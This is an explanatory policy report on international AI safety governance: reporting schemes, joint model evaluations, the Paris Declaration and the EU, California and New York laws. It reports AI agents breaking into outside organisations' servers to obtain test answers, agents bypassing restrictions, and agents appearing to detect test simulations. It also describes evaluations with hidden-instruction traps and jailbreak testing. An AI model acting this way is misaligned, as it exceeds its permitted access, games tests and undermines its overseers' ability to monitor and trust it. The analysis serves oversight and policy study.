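A hospital choosing a supplier would learn from these openings what triggers extra safeguards at OpenAI and what Microsoft thinks of reporting frameworks, but not which company classifies risks better. OpenAI's reply is more direct, but its meaning depends on what counts as "High" and "sufficiently", which the hospital would have to look up in the Preparedness Framework. It would then need to read Microsoft's equivalent, which uses different terms and thresholds.

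### Proposals for better reports

Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to set minimum expectations, give examples of good answers and add some quantitative measures. Companies should also state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. Companies would have a stronger reason to file if governments and large deployers considered the reports when buying AI systems or awarding funding. Another proposal is to tie updates to events, such as a big jump in capability or a major incident, instead of a yearly schedule. Under a yearly rule, a developer that reported in June could have a serious accident in July and not update the description of its safeguards for another eleven months.

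Version 2.0 has made some comparisons possible. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 31 reports submitted between June and September, and the OECD will use those that arrive by 15 January 2027 for a longer analysis. In an early result, *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents and that 20 of the 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe risk assessments that also cover an agent's tools, memory and the systems it connects to.

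The figure of eight is more informative than most of the first-round results because it shows that 18 organisations did not report the practice. A company that assesses only the model may overlook that its agent can delete a customer database. However, these counts are based on what companies say they do.

Participants in the first round have resisted ranking the reports. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations and presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency* reports that several participants strongly objected. They feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward those that were best at presenting themselves, since a company that admitted a weakness could rank below one that hid it.

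That is a fair objection to scoring reports that nobody has verified. But if readers cannot tell a strong report from a weak one, a company with good practices gains little by reporting them. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may oppose better comparisons because these would expose gaps. Companies can hardly prevent a ranking, since the reports are public and anyone may grade them, as SaferAI did with the developers' safety frameworks.

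### Incident and threat information between companies

A yearly report is too slow to warn developers about a new attack. Someone who finds a phrase that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may try it on rival chatbots the same afternoon. If an attacker tries the phrase on five developers' chatbots, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If that developer immediately warns the others, all five can block the attack.

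In a May 2026 brief, the industry's Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which is voluntary and often informal, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. Developers can share information with one another, with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, or with a government. A developer might, for example, brief an agency on a new capability, a new kind of threat or early red-teaming results. The G7's Hiroshima code also lists evaluation reports and attempts to get around safeguards among the things to share, and includes civil society and academia among the recipients.

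The public sees little of this exchange. Confidentiality keeps effective attack methods from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether companies share information promptly, or at all. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no information about Anthropic's framework for reporting serious incidents. It did find regular public reports on attempts to misuse Claude, and a promise to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level. Anthropic has since disclosed several accidents of its own, including the break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

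Companies find it easier to report an attacker's behaviour than their own mistakes. Warning others about an attacker makes a company look vigilant, but reporting that its own agents broke into somebody's servers invites lawsuits and bad press, while most of the benefit goes to competitors that learn from the report. American aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes the names before passing the information on. Hiding the source of an AI report would be harder, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and the details of an incident could easily identify the company.

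Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven choices that anyone designing such a system has to make:

- What the system is for.
- Who reports, and to whom.
- Which types of incident count.
- Whether the harm must have happened, or whether a near miss is enough.
- Whether reporting is compulsory.
- Whether reporters can stay anonymous.
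- What happens after a report.

The voluntary frameworks leave most details of incident reporting open. In the Hiroshima code, for example, the G7 asks companies to share information about incidents but does not define the term. If an agent escapes a test environment without doing damage, one developer might count that as an incident while another considers the test a success.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research centre GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents with AI agents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached firms and government evaluators. GovAI argues that existing regimes do not reliably lead to reports, independent investigations or lessons for the rest of the industry. The investigations after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered.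 Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

### The antitrust obstacle

Even willing companies face legal risk when they discuss safety with competitors. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They allege that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

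The subscribers will have to show an actual agreement between the companies. In a 2007 case about telephone companies, the US Supreme Court held that similar conduct by competitors is not enough on its own. Executives may hold the same opinion without having made a deal. But even a company that wins such a case can spend years on it, and its lawyers may advise staff to avoid future safety meetings.

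Before the lawsuit, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Supporters of an antitrust waiver can argue that legal uncertainty discourages even harmless talks, and that guidance does not stop private parties from suing. Opponents can reply that the same few companies dominate the market and could use safety meetings to agree on release dates or on standards that a smaller rival cannot afford. A waiver would have to be narrow enough to exclude such deals, which is difficult because "safety" is a broad term.

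Both sides can cite the history of cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in guidance that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress still added an explicit exemption the following year, which suggests that guidance alone had not reassured everyone.

Developers need an antitrust waiver much more if they want to slow down together than if they only want to share information about attacks. Warning a competitor about a stolen password or a new jailbreak does not raise prices or keep a product off the market, so existing law is probably not much of an obstacle. But an agreement to delay the next generation of models would restrict what customers can buy, which is the kind of effect antitrust law is meant to prevent, even if the companies' motive was to avoid a catastrophe.

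## Cooperation between governments

Competing companies that agree to delay their next models risk an antitrust suit, but governments can agree to such a delay by treaty. Governments can also take smaller steps that companies cannot take through a pledge. They can agree on official test methods, so that a result from London means the same in Tokyo, pool scarce experts, share classified intelligence about attackers, and warn one another through diplomatic channels.

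Governments can also recognise each other's test results. If ten governments each want to test five developers' models, they need fifty tests, but only five if each accepts the others' results. The European Union and the United States already do this with inspections of medicine factories. A government will only accept a foreign result if it trusts the method behind it, which is why much of the cooperation on AI so far has been about how to test.

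### The international network

The main body through which governments cooperate on AI safety began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each is represented by a government institute or office that evaluates AI. China and India are not members.

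In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator for 2026. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names. The network now concentrates on how to measure what a model can do, and has said much less about how much danger is acceptable.

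*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists eight points on which members agree. For example, evaluators should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. Five questions remained open, including whether evaluators should use a risk model, an account of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm. Without one, a high score on a chemistry test is little evidence of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical weapons.

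The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when members met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. It covers choosing a benchmark, drawing out a model's ability and finding faults in the test code. It also recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

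The network left out red-teaming, agents, tests of a model's tendencies, studies of how much a model helps a person with a task, and the interpretation of results. These are the hard parts of deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so an evaluator could follow every step and still not know whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. Members plan to work on agents next.

### Three joint tests

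*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint tests, the most recent from July 2025. Members ran them mainly to compare methods, and no release decision depended on the results.

| | First test, late 2024 | Second test, early 2025 | Third test, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four anonymous models, two in each strand |
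| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking exercises |
| Languages | Fourteen, for general knowledge only | Ten | Nine, for fraud and leaks only |
| Lead institutes | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and United Kingdom |

In the first test, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. Singapore found 89.9% of the answers correct, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to differences in how each team's software read the answers and in the maximum answer length it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

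If a treaty had required 95%, the model would at first have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries. Even after the correction, it would have failed in Britain, though by less than the test's 0.6-point margin of error.

The reading test produced a wider gap, with the model scoring 73.3 out of 100 in Britain and 82.7 in the United States. This time the gap arose because the American team had put more work into its prompts and asked the model to reason step by step, not because anyone had made a mistake. Governments that want comparable scores therefore have to agree on how much effort to put into prompting, as well as on the questions.

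The second test covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, and native speakers reviewed the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though results in all languages were within roughly 10–15% of those in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest.

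The native speakers also noticed problems that a count of refusals would miss. In Swahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin, the models sometimes gave a warning and then partial instructions for the harmful act. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, they tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite, so software that looks for a plain "no" could misjudge a safe answer. Few companies or countries have experts in all ten languages, which is probably the best argument for the network's joint work.

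The third test covered agents. In one strand, Singapore gave two models simulated tools, such as email and banking functions, and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. The rate reached 60–70% in the best combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99% in the earlier test of conversations.

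Those figures measure incompetence as well as danger. An agent failed if it refused an innocent task, and on some tasks it failed if it couldn't work its tools. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed during execution. The sample was also too small to rank most of the languages. With 156 tasks and one run, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

Two other models acted as judges and disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. The model judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. A few agents also appeared to detect that they were in a simulation.

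Britain led the other strand, on hacking exercises. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the text agents could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test machines affected 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

Adan and colleagues criticise how the network divided the work. The lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments, which were among the least reliable for Swahili. No published record shows that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three tests. Money alone doesn't explain this, since Canada is rich, and either country may have chosen its role. Still, a government that cannot repeat a test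 has to trust the result, so recognising another country's tests becomes closer to depending on that country. The United States helped lead the first test but is not listed among the participants in the next two.

### Who signed the Paris Declaration

The network measures models but makes no promises about them. On 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, governments and companies signed a declaration that does. It is a different text from the one that 58 countries signed at the Paris summit of February 2025. The fullest list of governments is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

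- Governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- Companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

The official lists of endorsers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI, and four civil society groups, including SaferAI, which graded the developers' safety frameworks. Canada's page was posted on the day of the meeting and describes the list as open to new endorsements. That probably explains why the Dutch list includes the three additional governments, but not why it omits Sakana AI.

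The Élysée and Dutch versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not.

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also names China, Google and Meta as absent. Neither list includes xAI, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Only two of the six companies behind September's Joint Commitment at the White House, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in Paris. Only four of the network's ten members signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom.

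### What the signatories promised

Each of the declaration's three main commitments combines firm verbs with looser ones. The last column of the table below lists suggested evidence for determining whether the signatories had acted.

| Subject | Firm wording | Qualified wording | What would count as carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Signatories "are committed to establishing" one | Common standards "would" support it | A published method that several signatory governments apply to the same model |
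| Published results | Signatories "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standard format, in a shared repository | The repository "could" hold red-teaming protocols and stress-test results | A public site where readers can compare reports on different models |
| Safety standards | Signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Governments "recognize the need" for clear liability law | Each government names its standards and the authority that enforces them |
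| Independent evaluation | Developers commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | They support outside evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | For each major model, the evaluators' names and access, or a reason why there were none |
| Shutdown | Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" | Only for operations "within their control" | A shutdown drill with an outside observer |
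| Incident alerts | Signatories "are committed to information sharing" | They "recognize the value of" agreeing on how to classify incidents | A shared definition, a contact point in each country and a deadline for warnings |
| Whistleblowers | Governments "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" | For concerns about systemic risks, "on reasonable grounds" | A working channel and legal protection for those who use it |

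The first commitment, on evaluation, covers misuse in cyberattacks and CBRN weapons as well as loss of control. Its goal is firm, but it sets no date and puts nobody in charge. The signatories say the international network can help make results comparable, but none promised to accept another's findings. They also did not say who decides which findings are too sensitive to publish, so a developer or government could withhold most of a report as too sensitive and still claim to have published the rest.

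On responsibility, the strongest phrase in the text is "strict compliance", but it applies to standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so it requires little in a country whose authorities have none. The promise to support outside evaluators is qualified twice, since support should also be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives evaluators limited access today could therefore continue to do so.

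The shutdown promise is more useful because it applies during training and internal use, when most outsiders cannot see what a model is doing. It cannot apply to copies of open-weight models on other people's computers. Developers only "acknowledge" the related danger of abliteration, which means altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They also recognise the importance of reporting lines that protect internal researchers. OpenAI signed about a month after its public dispute with three dismissed safety researchers.

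The commitment on alerts is the least specific. Signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but they agreed only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" when it comes to how governments and companies would warn one another. For example, if a Canadian laboratory found that its agents had broken into servers in Norway, the text doesn't specify whom it should notify or how soon.

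The French group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both points are fair, but the declaration's whistleblower channels and shutdown mechanisms are specific enough for a journalist to ask about in a year.

### The United Nations

The United Nations includes countries that smaller groups leave out. In August 2025 its General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year. Its reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, much like those of the UN's climate panel. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

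The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel can give governments without their own institutes an account of the risks that does not come from a developer. It has no right to enter a laboratory or test an unreleased model, so its findings will depend on what developers, evaluators and national institutes disclose.

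The UN Security Council can in principle adopt resolutions on AI that bind every UN member. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto such a resolution, and the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, would be voting on limits to their own industries. The Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, and the Paris signatories later cited that meeting, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork for their own text.

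### The United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This matters because neither country signed in Paris, and most developers of the most capable models are based in one of the two. If an AI agent on an American server broke into a Chinese power company without anyone ordering it to attack, officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick message could prevent retaliation.

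A channel of this kind works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two sides also need to agree on which incidents to report, and a government that reports an accident reveals a weakness to its main rival. But both governments have a strong interest in avoiding an accidental conflict, so this channel has a better chance of working than a general promise to share information.

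China also has a voluntary framework. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The first version separates risks inherent in the technology, such as biased data and models that are hard to explain, from risks in its use. It lists safeguards for each and gives separate guidance to developers, service providers and users.

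Much of this resembles the NIST profile, but the scope is wider. The committee included the danger that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power over people, which NIST left out as speculative. It also listed interference in other countries' internal affairs. In the second version, it added effects on jobs and the environment, gave more weight to loss of control and proposed five grades of risk. The grade depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. These principles for sorting risks don't include a test result at which a developer must stop.

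In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier risks. These commitments overlap heavily with the White House pledges of 2023, but include no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky. American and Chinese developers have already made roughly the same promise, at least on red-teaming, and this gives their governments a starting point for cooperation.

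### Broad agreement or precise rules

A common objection to wide agreements is that each new signatory adds a reason to weaken the text. A rule that has to suit Bahrain, Norway, Microsoft and a small open-weight developer will probably include qualifiers such as "as appropriate", which let each signatory decide how to apply it. By this argument, a few governments of countries with frontier developers should agree on exact rules and let others join later.

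The Paris text only partly supports the objection. Its wording was soft even though the United States, China, Google and Meta all stayed out. Who the signatories are may matter more than how many there are. Companies helped negotiate the duties that apply to them, and the loosest phrase about developers concerns outsiders' access to their models.

Defenders of the slower approach reply that shared methods have to come before shared rules. The first joint test is good evidence for this, because three competent institutes could not at first agree on how well one model did primary-school mathematics, so they could not have applied a precise legal limit consistently. Common methods are also in wide demand. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four open letters on AI oversight from that year and found calls for shared standards in three. However, few people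 had signed more than one letter, and he saw a serious lack of coordination among the organisers.

The reply is convincing for any rule that depends on a score, such as a ceiling on how much a model may help with a cyberattack, but much less convincing for duties that require no measurement. Without a science of evaluation, the Paris signatories could have agreed in November to name contact points, set a 24-hour deadline for warning one another about an escaped agent, and require developers to say which outsiders tested a model.

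Waiting for better methods also has a drawback, because the models keep changing. The network took twenty months to produce guidance on the simplest kind of test, and by then companies were running agents in large numbers. A small group of its members could move faster by testing one new model together before its release, with a method agreed in advance, and publishing where their results differed.

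## What binding law adds

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents and penalize those that don't. The Paris signatories, by contrast, set no deadline for warning anyone about an escaped agent. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

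### Who has to comply

All three laws identify the most capable models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. This is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before the model exists. Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk above 10^25 operations, unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

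A common rule of thumb for the total number of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments would take about 3 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would be subject to the EU's strictest duties but would have no duties under the two state laws.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable. The states add a revenue test, reserving most duties for "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a developer that meets only the computing threshold must still publish a high-level transparency report, and any frontier developer must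 report critical incidents.

| | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Developer describes its own approach | Developer describes its own approach |
| Publication | Summary of training content | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
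| Incident reports | To the AI Office "without undue delay" | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | EU directive protects people who report breaches | Protection for staff who manage critical risks, and an anonymous channel at large developers | No special rule, though general state labour law applies |
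| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a large developer, EU penalties could be much higher than California's. A developer with a turnover of 30 billion could owe the EU 900 million. A single Californian penalty would equal about eighteen minutes of its revenue, although a court could find several violations.

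Only the EU requires developers to test their models. According to the Assembly's analysis, California requires developers to say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks but sets no standard they must meet. A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A large developer that did very little testing might therefore comply if it honestly said so.

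None of the three laws specifies a test result that automatically stops a release. New York came closest in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version that barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's.

California's whistleblower rule, part of SB 53, lets employees who assess or manage critical risks take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. SB 53 might offer him little protection for those conversations, though other employment law could still protect him.

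### Attempts to change or override the laws

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It kept the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, and enforcement of those rules began on schedule.

The American state laws face a more basic threat, because Congress can replace them with a federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to put an override into the annual defence bill, but the final version left it out. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), 36 state attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose it.

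President Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the outcome depends on judges or Congress. As of early December 2026, no federal statute or court ruling is known to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### The EU Code of Practice as a hybrid

No company has to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but every provider of such a model in the EU market has to carry out the legal duties beneath it. Incident reporting shows how the two fit together. The Act gives providers of the riskiest models no number of days, only the phrase "without undue delay". Signatories to the Code's safety chapter promise a first report within these periods of learning that their model was involved:

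- Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A signatory that keeps to these periods can cite the Code as evidence that it reported without undue delay. A company that has not signed may use another method, but it has to persuade the Commission that the method is adequate. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but it deprives the company of its simplest proof of compliance, and the Commission can take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

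Signatories also send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model by the time they release it. European officials can therefore read evidence that buyers and journalists never see. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

More than two dozen companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

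The law still applied to Meta after it refused to sign the Code. The Commission told companies that had not signed to expect more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how they comply.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff.

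The EU AI Office's first known step concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and incidents in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced that the Office had requested information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.

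The OECD checks that companies have answered every question in its reporting scheme, but the European Commission can fine a company that ignores a formal request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. This power is the clearest practical difference so far between law and a reporting scheme such as the OECD's. The Commission is not publicly known to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model yet.

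### How a voluntary promise gains legal force

A promise can also become enforceable without a law that repeats its content.

Under SB 53, a large developer must write and publish a safety framework and then comply with it. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, but failing to follow its framework can cost it up to $1 million. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its framework (Fortune, 2026). The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had reached that risk level and that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

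The dispute shows a weakness in the approach. Writing "we will" exposes a company to a legal risk that "we may consider" avoids, so lawyers have a reason to soften every sentence. A developer may also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. In February 2026, nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The law required the company to explain the change but did not let the state block it.

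Consumer-protection law applies to companies' statements rather than their safety frameworks. Most American states forbid companies to deceive customers, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar federal rule. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The complaint makes ten claims over more than eighty pages, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The prosecutor has to identify a statement precise enough to be false. "We monitor every test" could qualify, but "we care about safety" is closer to advertising talk, which courts usually ignore.

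Purchasing contracts are the third route, and the one most open to an ordinary organisation. A hospital could require its chatbot supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, report dangerous errors within 48 hours and retest after every update. If the supplier failed, the hospital could terminate the contract or claim its losses. Normally only the parties can enforce a contract, so an outsider whose servers an AI agent attacks usually couldn't use it to make a claim. A small clinic will also have trouble changing a large supplier's standard terms, though governments buy enough to demand more.

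### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the first binding international treaty on AI. Early signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Signing expresses an intention, but a government is bound only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force. To enter into force, the treaty needed five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council.

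The convention binds governments, not developers. They must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess risks, offer remedies to people whose rights a system has violated, and maintain independent oversight. Each government chooses whether to apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. The convention leaves out national security and includes no fines and no danger thresholds for frontier models. It is legally stronger than the Paris Declaration, but its instructions for an AI laboratory are much less specific.

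### One incident, several instruments

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had breached its systems. KQED reports that the company counted more than 17,000 automated actions. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own agents, which had been taking an internal test of hacking ability and were trying to get the answers. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Nobody was injured, and the damage was mainly the cost of the breach and the response to it.

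| Instrument | Whom OpenAI had to tell | By when | How it applied | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Without undue delay | OpenAI reported, but lawyers dispute the Act's reach | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, with no power to fine until August |
| EU Code | AI Office | Five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI had signed | None of its own |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | State official put it below the threshold | Up to $1 million, had a duty existed |
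| RAISE Act | New York's new AI office | 72 hours | Not yet in effect | Up to $1 million for a first violation, from 2027 |
| Hiroshima code | Unspecified | No deadline | Asked companies in general terms to share incident information | None |

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. A provider must report a "serious incident", which the Act defines by its result: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copying test answers from a company's servers does not obviously qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

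A second difficulty is that the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that its unreleased model was in a laboratory test. The Commission could answer that the test was no longer confined to a laboratory once the agents reached another company's servers, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was not the pre-release model. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats the reach of the Act as an open question, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute it.

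OpenAI appears to read the duty narrowly. In September, outside researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report with the AI Office on that incident or on another in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board. OpenAI maintained that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and public information, and said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which offers some reassurance to companies that fear it will look like one.

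California law did not clearly require OpenAI to file anything. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI, and that none of them triggered the law.

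Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. California, New York and Illinois, which has its own law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, at the least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided three conditions hold together:

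- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they tried to hide it.
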